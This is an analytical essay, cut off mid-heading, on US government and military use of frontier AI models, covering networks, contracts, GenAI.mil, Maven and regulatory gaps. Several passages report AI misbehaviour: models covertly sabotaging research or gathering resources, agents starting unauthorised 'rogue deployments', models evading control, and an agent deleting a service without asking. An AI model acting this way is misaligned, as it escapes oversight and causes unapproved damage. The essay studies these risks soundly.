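# Government and national-security deployments of frontier AI as a third source of catastrophic risk

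## How frontier AI came to be used on government and military networks

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The best-known ones come from the American developers OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and xAI (Grok; owned by the rocket company SpaceX since 2026). Since 2025 these companies have supplied their models to US defence and intelligence agencies. At first only a few specialists had access, but the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025) later opened the models to its whole workforce. Some now run on networks that carry military secrets.

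People who study catastrophic risk from AI, meaning harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control, have mostly looked at developers' internal use of their own models and the sale of models to the public and businesses. Government use may be a third setting for such risk. Whether it deserves separate treatment depends on what the models can access, who can monitor them and who can stop them. The way agencies bought and installed the models determines much of this.

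In its simplest use, a model answers questions that a person types. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a database or an email account, so that it can work through a many-step task with little prompting. The government programmes use models in both ways.

### Networks and Impact Levels

The Pentagon keeps information of different sensitivity on separate networks. NIPRNet carries unclassified information and has a controlled link to the internet. SIPRNet carries information classified up to secret, and JWICS carries top-secret information. A user on SIPRNet cannot reach a chatbot on the open internet, so a company that wants to serve that user has to run a copy of its model on machines inside the classified network.

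Rules for such machines come from the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which grades cloud services by "Impact Level". The grade combines the sensitivity of the data with the damage that would follow if the data leaked, became corrupt or became unavailable. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025) contains definitions of four levels:

- IL2 covers public material and some unclassified data of low sensitivity.
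- IL4 covers "controlled unclassified information", which is not secret but which a law or government policy requires agencies to protect.
- IL5 covers the same kind of information where it needs stronger protection, together with unclassified data from national security systems.
- IL6 covers classified information up to secret.

IL6 differs from the lower levels in its physical setup. According to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*, the cloud must be a closed environment that connects only to SIPRNet, with hardware physically separate from that of any customer outside the defence department and federal government. Microsoft staffs its own IL6 service with US citizens who hold security clearances. DISA still expects the infrastructure to be an exact or close copy of the provider's commercial offering, which presumably makes it easier to move a commercial product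 to IL6.

IL7's status is less clear. DISA's 2025 guide does not include the level and directs customers who need a cloud above secret to the intelligence agencies' services. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes IL7 as a "semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems, and DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* describes it similarly, with top-secret data as the main case. The Pentagon uses the label in its announcements, so it is best read as shorthand for top secret and above.

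DISA first grants a cloud service a provisional authorisation at a given impact level, and then the official responsible for a particular system accepts the risk of placing that system's data there. A chatbot with IL5 accreditation has met security requirements for handling sensitive data, but the accreditation is not evidence that its answers are accurate or that it behaves as its users intend.

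### Government versions of commercial models

Developers began by adapting products they already sold. In January 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Gov* (2025) announced a version of ChatGPT that agencies could host in their own part of Microsoft's Azure cloud. In June the company brought its public-sector work together under one programme, OpenAI for Government (OpenAI, 2025).

Anthropic aimed at classified work from the start. According to its *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (6 June 2025), agencies at the highest level of US national security were already using these custom models, and only people who worked in classified environments could use them. The company had shaped the models around feedback from government customers and said it had put them through the same safety testing as its other models. Its government business also reached beyond the Pentagon. In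 2025 it announced that it was expanding Claude access to more than 10,000 staff at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, whose research includes nuclear deterrence.

Google had a different advantage, because it owns a cloud as well as a model. Palmer (2025), an executive in the company's public-sector business, announced in May 2025 that Google Distributed Cloud had won IL6 authorisation, adding to its IL5 and top-secret accreditations. The authorisation also covered an air-gapped appliance, which works without a connection to the public internet.

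Most developers have no such infrastructure and depend on other companies to reach classified users. A cloud company supplies the accredited machines. A software company, or integrator, may then build the application that staff use to access the model. The application determines which data the model receives and how its output is displayed. Palantir, a data-analysis company, has been the most important integrator. Its software underlies the Maven Smart System, in which military personnel work with operational and intelligence data, and Claude entered classified work through Palantir. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former Pentagon adviser, told DefenseScoop that Anthropic was the first AI company on the classified side and paved the way for the rest.

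DISA's rules cover this layering, in which one company's software may run on a second company's infrastructure in a third company's data centre. Each layer inherits security compliance from the one beneath it, but the software still needs its own authorisation, and the company that holds the government contract is responsible for its subcontractors. A developer can therefore supply software to a classified network without building or running one, and an agency can keep an application while an integrator replaces the model underneath, as later happened with Maven.

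### The contracts of July 2025

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The combined $800 million is an upper limit, and actual spending may be lower. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) said the purpose was to develop "agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission areas", in which AI agents carry out parts of a job.

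The public announcement listed no prototypes, so it is unclear what the four companies agreed to build. Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, noted that the Pentagon had not specified the missions either, though it had earlier expressed interest in AI for intelligence analysis, campaigning, logistics and data collection. The intended uses went beyond office work. Doug Matty, then the head of the CDAO, spoke of using commercial AI in warfighting as well as in intelligence and business systems.

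Before the July awards, the CDAO was already giving military commands and the Joint Staff access to commercial models through an Army workspace that ran on software from the company Ask Sage. It was also offering other models through data platforms such as Maven.

Of the four recipients, xAI was the newest to this market. Right after the award, it announced a product line called Grok for Government, while Grok was under scrutiny for producing racist and antisemitic comments following an update.

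### GenAI.mil

Until then, few Pentagon employees had generative AI at work. James Mazol, the deputy under secretary of defense for research and engineering, said that roughly 80,000 had it when the second Trump administration took office, and that many of them used models that military laboratories had built for themselves (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*).

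The department changed this on 9 December 2025, when it launched GenAI.mil, a web portal for commercial models at IL5, starting with Google's Gemini for Government. The department meant the portal for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors, and officials promised that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Staff found a pop-up on their screens reading "I want YOU to use AI", and some had never heard of the initiative (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*).

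The department offered the portal to three million people, but fewer have used it. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) nonetheless refers to a platform "used by 3 million" personnel. The same month, the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* reported just over one million unique users after two months. The count was 1.3 million at the start of May 2026 and 1.7 million by the end of August. On 22 September, Mazol repeated the August figure and added that about half a million people used generative AI nearly every day.

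Two days after Mazol spoke, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) attributed that weekly figure to a top Pentagon official. It is hard to reconcile with the total of 1.7 million, because the portal cannot have had more users in one week than it has ever had. Either the 1.7 million was out of date by late September, which is possible because two new models had just arrived, or the two officials were counting different things. The lower figure is better supported, since both the department and Mazol gave it.

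The number of users is also a poor measure of how much people rely on the portal. In May the department reported "tens of millions" of prompts over five months from its 1.3 million users, an average of fewer than four per person per week. Heavy users must account for a large share of those prompts, and many others probably tried the portal and seldom came back.

The figures for agents are even harder to interpret. A senior official said in spring 2026 that staff had created 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil, and the department's announcement of 1 May put the number at "hundreds of thousands". Yet *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an official with access to the portal who complained in September of being unable to build agents on it, link other software to it or have it work inside an email inbox. The official claimed to get as much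 done in 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude subscription as in four hours on government systems. The Pentagon does train personnel to build agents, so the complaint cannot hold for everyone. Many of the "agents" in the official count may be little more than saved assistants with standing instructions for a routine job.

### Eight companies on classified networks

Early in 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over the limits the company wanted to place on the use of Claude, and designated the company a supply-chain risk. Claude was then the only one of the four original models in classified use, so the department needed substitutes quickly. On 1 May 2026 it announced agreements to bring AI onto its IL6 and IL7 networks "for lawful operational use". The first release listed SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, and Oracle joined the list a few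 hours later.

The eight companies do different jobs. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX supply their own frontier models. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle run clouds, NVIDIA is best known for the chips that most AI runs on, and Reflection is a young company backed by NVIDIA. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said he wanted a mix of open-source models, proprietary models and infrastructure companies so that the department would never again depend on one partner. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* describes the intended uses in broad terms, as combining data, helping commanders understand a situation and supporting decisions in "complex operational environments".

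An agreement of this kind does not mean that a system is already working. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were already on contract while others were still settling details. The department gave no installation dates or sums of money, and DefenseScoop could not determine which of the eight companies had authorisation to operate on classified networks. Two months later, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), from Senator Warren's office, still described the integration as something the Pentagon planned to do.

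By September at least part of the plan was in effect. Michael told reporters that Maven users who had seen the newer versions of ChatGPT liked them much better than Claude, and that they found Grok faster than either. The comparison makes sense only if all these models had run in Maven. Mazol said the same month that the department would also spread frontier models to SIPRNet, JWICS and Special Access Programs, the most tightly restricted category of secret work.

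### ChatGPT and Grok join the portal

Unclassified deployment went more slowly than the department had promised. Work on a version of ChatGPT for controlled unclassified information began in February 2026, and an OpenAI official said in June that it would arrive in early July, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). It went live on 31 August as ChatGPT Mil. Grok for Government, which SpaceX supplies under the brand Starshield AI, joined the portal the same day.

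ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government both have IL5 accreditation. The Department of War presented ChatGPT Mil as a tool for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration, with the commercial product's chat window, file handling and custom assistants. Data that staff enter stays inside the government environment, and OpenAI does not train its models on it. Grok for Government has several reasoning modes. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* also lists "reusable playbooks", which store an office's working methods. The department's examples of uses for Grok were market research by procurement staff and supply chain management.

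The principal government versions, with the setting in which each first became available, are these:

| Product | Developer | Setting | Available | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Gov | OpenAI | An agency's own Microsoft cloud | Announced January 2025 | OpenAI |
| Claude Gov | Anthropic | Classified environments only | In use by June 2025 | Anthropic |
| Gemini for Government | Google | GenAI.mil, IL5 | December 2025 | Vincent |
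| ChatGPT Mil | OpenAI | GenAI.mil, IL5 | 31 August 2026 | Department of War |
| Grok for Government | xAI (SpaceX) | GenAI.mil, IL5 | 31 August 2026 | Vincent |

### The move away from Claude

Claude never reached GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon began removing it from the classified networks. On 10 September 2026 Michael estimated that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models. He said the work in Maven and other Palantir systems had moved months earlier and the rest would move by the end of the month. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported the ruling on 25 September. The ruling left the department with no immediate legal reason to reverse course.

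Michael's estimate deserves some caution because he was a party to the dispute and did not explain whether the 90% referred to systems, users or tasks. By December 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed that the remaining 10% had moved. The department's agencies may also have acted differently from one another. Breaking Defense noted in May that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was reportedly using Anthropic's unreleased Mythos model despite the ban. If the estimate is roughly right, though, the Pentagon replaced the model behind most of its classified AI work in little more than half a year.

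### Beyond the United States

All of these contracts and figures are American, but other armed forces can also use models from the same companies without a supply agreement. In July 2026 the defence publication C4ISRNet reported that Chinese military researchers had used leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI systems for defence. This use is less direct than the Pentagon's, because the researchers used the American models to develop their own systems. It still matters to American policy, because competition with other states is one of the main arguments against restraint. In September the Pentagon's top AI officer rejected calls for a slowdown in AI development as "unilateral disarmament", Graham reported.

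## Internal use, commercial products and the argument for a third category

A locus of risk is a setting where people use a model and where a catastrophe could start. Sorting risks by locus is useful because the people who could prevent the harm and the rules that bind them differ between settings.

Researchers usually distinguish internal from commercial deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a primer from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025), defines internal deployment as making an AI system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Commercial deployment means supplying a model to the public or to businesses. To contrast the two, the primer draws on the International AI Safety Report, a 2025 expert review, which describes external deployment as going "either publicly or to private customers". That description leaves out government customers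 such as defence ministries. The omission is probably a matter of wording, but it shows how little thought the field had given to states as users.

The definition of internal deployment is disputed. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) defines it by the model's task. A model counts as internally deployed if people inside the company use it for work that shapes the developer's own research, training or infrastructure, even if the company also sells the model. The paper uses this definition because many models that do safety-critical work inside a company are also on the market. Neither definition clearly covers an intelligence service that runs a model on its own network, because the service did not develop the model and its work does not shape the developer's research.

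### Why researchers worry about internal use

Developers have their newest models before anyone else does. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it, and finished a speech model called Voice Engine more than a year before making it public. Stix and colleagues expected such gaps to grow, because a developer may gain more from using a model for AI research than from selling it as a product that rivals can buy. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (August 2025) described a newer example, an OpenAI model that performed at gold-medal level in a leading mathematics competition but would not be released for months.

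A developer may also run its own models under looser conditions. For research, some companies keep "helpful-only" versions trained to comply with any request. Employees may be able to rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's request. If the model helps to build its successor, it needs access to code and computing power, and perhaps to the weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, compare this with outside customers' access, which is through a logged interface with limited permissions. They also point out that a product on the market attracts user complaints, independent research and press coverage, while internal use produces none of these.

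Stix and colleagues worry about two outcomes. A model covertly pursuing its own goals could sabotage safety research or gather resources while automating the developer's work, and nobody might notice until it was hard to stop. A small group inside a company could also use a large, secret lead in capability to gain political power. Acharya and Delaney, in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, add the danger that a foreign state steals or sabotages a model before release.

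The evidence for all this was thin in 2025, and Stix and colleagues called parts of their account speculative because the companies had published so little. Outsiders have seen more since then. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, which tests AI models, access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), including the raw reasoning the models write out before answering. METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very robust. It expected agents to become able to make them substantially more robust within months. Charnock and colleagues also report that a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

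Such access depends on goodwill. Any of the four companies could have left METR's exercise without saying so publicly, and all of them could redact what they had shared. The period of purely internal use has become shorter in some cases. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, from 24 February 2026, and that the company announced it on 7 April. Anthropic then gave the model to a small group of cybersecurity partners and had no plan to sell it generally.

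### The argument in four steps

The case for treating government use separately is an analogy with internal use:

1. Internal use is dangerous because the models have high privilege (sensitive access and real authority), are the most capable in existence and run with lighter safeguards, while outsiders see little of what happens.
2. Government deployments share these features.
3. The oversight that lawmakers and companies built for internal use and for commercial products does not cover government deployments.
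4. Government deployments therefore need separate treatment.

Premises 2 and 3 are empirical and can be checked against contracts, network permissions and the text of laws. Premise 1 is only partly empirical. One can check whether a developer's models have wide access, but the claim that wide access could lead to catastrophe is a forecast, since no such catastrophe has happened. The conclusion is practical, and it depends on the unstated assumption that government use needs different remedies. A new category would add little if deleting one clause from an existing law were enough.

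Premise 1 also combines several features, and how far the analogy extends depends on which of them creates most of the danger. It extends easily to a military network if the danger comes mainly from privilege, but hardly at all if it comes mainly from models that help to build their successors, because an agency that runs a finished model is not training the next one. Premise 2 likewise contains four separate claims, which may not all hold for every deployment. An office assistant on GenAI.mil has much less access than a model in an intelligence system may have, and agencies do not always get the newest model.

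### What the laws leave out

Premise 3 is the easiest to check. California's SB 53 is the first American state law aimed at frontier developers (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It defines "deploying" a model as making it available to a third party for use, so supplying a government agency counts just as supplying a bank does. Developers must publish a report on each new model, and large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments. Large developers must also assess the risks of using their models internally and send the state a summary, normally every three months.

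The gap lies in the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which a model helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. The definition excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027, has the same exclusion, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July bill that would require developers to review risks before using a model internally, also has it. Eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

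The definition still covers unlawful federal activity and the activity of foreign governments, so the exclusion is narrower than it may look. It is also unclear whether the exclusion would apply if a model evaded an agency's control during a lawful programme. A developer could argue that the risk came from the programme, while a state attorney general could argue that it came from the model.

European law has a broader gap. Article 2 of the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, exempts AI systems that are "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* says that research and development before a market release is also exempt. A developer that sells the same model to European businesses still has duties for those sales.

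The rules for internal use are incomplete too. Kwon and Casper point out that SB 53 requires a review before a developer uses a model "extensively" inside the company but does not define that word, and that regulators have no independent way to check what they receive. Still, American lawmakers created some duties for internal use, however weak, but excluded federal use. Research has a similar gap. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes military applications as an important part of AI safety governance but leaves them out of its scope.

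Premise 3 therefore holds for the main laws on frontier AI. However, agencies still supervise government use through their own rules and inspectors. If these worked well, they would weaken the case for new treatment even though premise 3 is true.

### Three rival classifications

One could accept most of these facts and still see no need for a third category.

Government use can be treated as an ordinary enterprise product under stricter rules, though this view fits GenAI.mil better than classified use. An agency buys a model much as a hospital or bank does, and those customers also run software on private networks, hold confidential data and keep the public out. Buying a model does not give an agency the powers that make internal use distinctive, such as starting training runs or editing the developer's code. Where the Pentagon differs from a business, it often adds precautions, including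 accredited clouds and cleared staff. On GenAI.mil, the products resemble their commercial versions and most of the work is paperwork. Classified use differs more from commercial use. Much of the safety of commercial products comes from outsiders who notice faults and complain, and few outsiders can do that on a secret network. The military, unlike a bank, can also order a strike on the basis of a model's answer.

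A second view is that government use is a form of internal use. Stix and colleagues list "government partners" among the groups that might receive access to a developer's internal system. They also mention that companies could merge with government projects or come under partial state control, and expect many of the same concerns to remain if that happened. A custom model that a few cleared people use for sensitive work, out of public view, closely resembles a model used inside a laboratory. On this view, the remedies for internal use would also apply to government use. Delaney and colleagues, for example, want developers to write regular risk reports, with the sensitive parts in a confidential annex for regulators.

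Internal use keeps training, operation and monitoring within one organisation, so an employee who sees a model misbehave can take the problem to the people who trained it. On a classified network, however, an agency, an integrator, a cloud company and a developer may divide these jobs, and the developer may not see the logs. The developer's risk report would then omit the incidents that mattered most.

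One could also accept that government use is distinct and still consider it a minor concern beside the developers' own use. Kwon and Casper describe internal deployment as "upstream" of external deployment. A developer's model writes code and data for the next model, so a flaw can pass into that successor, which then goes to every customer, including the Pentagon. An agency's copy is at the end of this chain, so a fault in it harms only what that agency can affect. On this view, anyone with limited time and money should work on the developers first, and government systems would become safer as a result.

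This objection is harder to answer than the other two because it is probably right about the order of events, and a flaw at the source does spread further. But some harms don't depend on a successor model. A false warning of an attack could do damage if a single commander believed it, and a government could misuse a model that worked as its developer intended. Whether such harms are minor depends on their size and likelihood, not on whether they arise upstream.

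### Four hard cases

Deployments often fall into more than one of these categories. A workable test is which organisation acts on the model's output and whether outsiders can see the result.

An unclassified chat assistant for millions of staff, such as GenAI.mil, belongs with commercial products. Officials act on its answers, but mostly in office work, and the public uses closely related models and will find many of the same faults. The assistant would no longer belong in that category if it became an agent with permission to alter payroll, logistics or weapons-maintenance records. Those permissions would matter more than the number of users.

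A model inside a classified mission system, such as Palantir's Maven, is the clearest case for a third category. Its use legally counts as deployment because the developer has supplied it to a third party, but the usual market signals are missing. Neither definition of internal deployment applies, because the user is a separate organisation with its own purposes. The model's access can still resemble an employee's, and *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) proposes taking the kind of precautions with such models that agencies take with cleared personnel.

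The definitions conflict when an unreleased model is on loan to an intelligence agency. The National Security Agency's reported use of Mythos is close to this case. Delaney and colleagues include unreleased models under internal use. Stix and colleagues consider a system internal only while it is exclusive to the developer, which is hard to reconcile with their own mention of government partners. The test classifies this case more clearly as government deployment, because the agency acts on the output. It may also be the riskiest of the four cases, since it combines a model that few outsiders have examined with the secrecy and powers of a state.

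A model that government testers are evaluating should be classed with the developer's internal work. Under both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, supplying a model to others does not count as deploying it if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Testing usually adds scrutiny. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers access to unreleased versions of the filters that screen requests and answers. The testers found ways around the filters, and the companies used the findings to strengthen the filters. But the purpose can change from testing to operations. An agency could test a model's ability to break into computers and then use it to break into an adversary's, perhaps without any new transfer of the model that would prompt another review.

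### A worked example

A rough calculation can show when a small number of government uses would cause more expected harm than a vast number of ordinary ones. Expected harm is the number of uses multiplied by the chance that a use leads to a harmful act, the chance that nobody stops the act, and the harm an unstopped act does. The figures below are invented, and one unit of harm is the average damage from an unstopped act in commercial use.

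| Setting | Uses | Chance of a harmful act | Chance it goes unstopped | Harm per act | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial products | 1 billion | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 | 1 | 10 |
| Developer's own use | 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Classified government use | 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 2 | 10,000 | 50 |

With these numbers, 10,000 classified uses produce five times the expected harm of a billion commercial ones. Commercial use leads to an average of ten unstopped acts and government use to 0.005, so government use produces more expected harm only if an unstopped act there does more than 2,000 times as much harm as one in commercial use.

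Commercial use has 100,000 times the volume of government use, and weak oversight alone cannot close that gap. Even if nobody ever stopped a harmful act in government, the chance of such an act going unstopped would rise only to 1, which is 100 times the commercial figure. Where the models are similar, the chance of a harmful act may be similar too. Harm per act would then have to be more than 1,000 times as great in government for government use to pose the greater risk, so harm per act decides the comparison.

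The other inputs can still reverse a close result. Security vetting might make government users a tenth as likely to misuse a model, which would cut the government figure to 5, below the commercial one. A version that refused fewer requests might make harmful acts ten times as likely, which would raise the figure to 500.

METR and Delaney and colleagues sort their evidence on internal use under three headings that match these inputs fairly well. Motive covers the chance that a model attempts something harmful, opportunity covers the chance that the attempt succeeds, and means covers the harm its abilities allow. Delaney and colleagues place a model's permissions under opportunity, but in this calculation permissions also raise the harm per act, because a model can do more damage to a system it can change.

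The claim that government use is a minor concern depends on the harm per act in the table's middle row. The table uses 1,000 to represent flaws that spread to later models, but nobody has measured this quantity. At that value, government use has half the expected harm of the developer's own use. If the true value were 100, the developer's total would fall to 10 and government use would have the highest expected harm.

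The averages also don't show how the harm is distributed. The commercial row has about ten fairly small harms. The government row has roughly a 1 in 200 chance of one very large harm, and otherwise no harm. A long period without accidents would therefore be weak evidence that classified use is safe. It would be better to estimate the harm per act directly, based on which systems a model can reach and how much weight officials give its answers.

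## What access and authority the models are given

The damage a model could do depends largely on its privilege, meaning what it can access and how much officials rely on it. Official announcements rarely disclose more than the impact level, which covers neither.

### Five parts of privilege

Privilege has five parts:

- **Information** is everything the model can read when it produces an answer, from a file that a user uploads to a database that it can search.
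- **Tools** are functions that let it do something outside the conversation, such as send an email, run code or edit a record.
- **Network position** is the set of other systems that the machine running the model can reach, whether or not the model has a tool for them.
- **Standing authority** covers actions that take effect without a person approving each one.
- **Weight** is how far people act on the output without checking it.

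A model can have broad access to information but little authority to act, or the reverse. A chat assistant on a secret network might search thousands of intelligence reports but have no tools for taking action, so the worst it can do directly is give a bad answer. An agent that corrects addresses in a payroll system reads almost nothing sensitive, but it can change records, and if nobody approves each change, its mistakes take effect at once. Even on an air-gapped network, a model may be able to reach the systems that carry military orders.

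The weight people give a model's output is the hardest part of its authority to measure because no permission setting records it. A model that can only write text may still influence a strike if the officer who reads its summary believes it.

### Agents on GenAI.mil

Since March 2026, staff have been able to build their own agents on GenAI.mil with Agent Designer. *Gemini for Government* (Kelly, 2026) introduced this tool as a feature of Google's product for unclassified work. Users describe a job in ordinary language, and the tool assembles the agent. According to the Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer*, these agents can carry out multi-step tasks and take in various data sources, and staff can share them with their teams.

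Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026) has the most detailed figures. In less than five weeks, staff built 103,000 agents and used them in 1.1 million sessions, or about 11 per agent, where a session is one person using one agent once. A popular agent can account for thousands of sessions a week, so many of the others were probably used only once or twice. By mid-April, staff were running 180,000 sessions a week, below the average of more than 220,000 since the launch.

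Some of the most popular agents draft after-action reports or "staff estimates" of what an operation would need. Others describe images in writing or analyse financial data. They work with IL5 data and produce drafts, which a person is supposed to review. None of the examples in the launch announcement involves an agent changing a record in another system. Commercial agents sometimes have both the tools and the standing authority to make such changes. Breaking Defense mentions an Amazon agent that reportedly deleted an entire software service to upgrade it, without asking anyone, and caused a 13-hour outage.

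These figures seem to conflict with the complaint Vincent reported in September, from the official who could not build agents on the portal and worked far faster at home. But in July the portal's task force had taught sailors in Hawaii to build agents.

Part of the explanation may be that the portal's products differ. Agent Designer belongs to Gemini. ChatGPT Mil was less than two weeks old when the official spoke, and according to the press release that Vincent quoted, more features were to come. Access may also vary between offices.

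More likely, though, the official meant commercial agents that work directly in email and files, while the department also counts saved assistants as agents. If GenAI.mil cannot connect to an inbox or other software, staff have to copy text back and forth by hand, which would explain much of the lost time. On this reading, the portal's agents have a fair amount of information, few tools and very little standing authority.

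That could change soon. The same official described a "vision" of closing the gap, and Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September that the department was reconsidering how it integrates agents, Harper reported. Each new connection to an inbox or database would add tools, but the portal would stay at IL5.

Staff are already relying more on the models' output. Emil Michael said that reports to Congress that used to take 200 hours of staff time now take five, because staff load the source documents and the model writes the draft, according to The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*. Those five hours have to include any checking. Another official told Vincent that staff may not bring in work that they haven't run through AI at least once.

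### Language models in the Maven Smart System

Language models in Maven have much more information to work with. The version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024 and has added more since, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. CSIS, a Washington think tank, based its account partly on unpublished Palantir documents. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a strike proceeds roughly as follows:

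1. Computer-vision models scan satellite or drone images and draw a box around possible targets.
2. A person reviews these detections and selects one.
3. An algorithm ranks the forces that could strike it, using factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike.
4. The person chooses one of them and orders the strike.
5. Surveillance feeds show the result.

None of these steps requires a language model. The parts of Maven that combine data and assess damage predate language models, as Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) pointed out in March, when Claude was still the model in use.

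Users reach the language model through a separate layer of Palantir software. In a 2023 demonstration, an analyst asks an assistant about the battlefield in plain language, receives information and proposed courses of action, and then moves parts of the plan forward in the same window. CSIS describes several such tools. Maven Threads works on documents that users upload. Agent Studio provides assistants that can use an organisation's own information and tools. With Maven Logic, staff can build functions that run on a language model, and they don't need to write code. A former Maven technology chief also said that language models can search thousands of computer-vision detections for patterns over time.

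Accounts differ on how close the language model comes to choosing targets. Defense One concluded that Claude did not directly recommend targets and was more like a sophisticated interface that coordinated Maven's other parts. A radio interview guest, according to a transcript copied by Stealth Edit Watch, said that Claude could help with everything short of the final sign-off, including matching weapons to targets. Both accounts are second-hand. They are compatible if the computer-vision models find the targets and the language model helps with the planning that follows, but the second account still gives the language model a larger part in the decision.

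A person still has to approve the result, and Pentagon policy requires humans to select all targets. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) explains that after approval, Maven automatically sends target data and fire orders to artillery units, and that the Army's version connects directly to the system that commands artillery. A language model in Maven may therefore have little standing authority and still be only one human approval away from a weapon.

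How much protection that approval gives depends on how carefully people check the system's work. An anonymous official quoted by CSIS said that language models had made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. In exercises, a cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the work of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Some of the saving comes from no longer gathering data by hand, which does not weaken judgement, but 20 people also have far less time to examine each item than 2,000 did. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that staff may cross-check less because they assume the system has already done it. They want language models to have narrow roles, such as preparing sanitised versions of documents for allies.

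Some intelligence may reach commanders without human approval. Tom's Hardware quoted Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who led the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency in 2025, as saying that by June 2026 Maven would begin sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence that no human had touched. He did not specify which models would write it, and his agency mainly contributed computer vision to Maven. If the plan went ahead, Maven now has standing permission to send commanders this intelligence, but not to act for them.

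Maven has also grown, from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, according to Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) reported that Maven had replaced six to ten other systems and was taking in data on logistics, readiness, supply chains and budgets. As Maven expands, a model inside it may gain information and a more central position in the network without anyone deciding to give the model more privilege.

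### The tools built at Transportation Command

Such access can grow quickly. When the war with Iran began in February, US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo around the world, put data scientists on the floor of its operations centre. They had 24 hours to deliver a first version of each application and built about 33 in two weeks, all inside Maven, according to Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*.

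One tool read incoming State Department cables and picked out those that might affect the command, such as news that a country had restricted flights over its territory. It monitored the cables and wrote reports without being prompted each time, so staff no longer had to go through hundreds of pages. The team then applied it to data on aircraft movements and cargo. Each morning the commander could ask what had happened in the past 24 hours and get a summary in about 15 seconds, including how many movements were late. Four or five people used to spend hours preparing that summary.

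Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer, did not identify the model. CSIS wrote that Claude had powered Maven's language-model functions up to that point, so the tool probably ran on Claude.

Judging by the public description, the system had no tools in the sense used here, since it could not divert an aircraft or reorder cargo. But it could read a great deal, and its output went straight to a four-star general. Its weight was high partly because a reader can question a wrong number in a summary but cannot easily notice that an important cable is missing. Some of the prototypes were still in use in the autumn, and other commands could also use the systems.

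### Deciding what is secret and which software is safe

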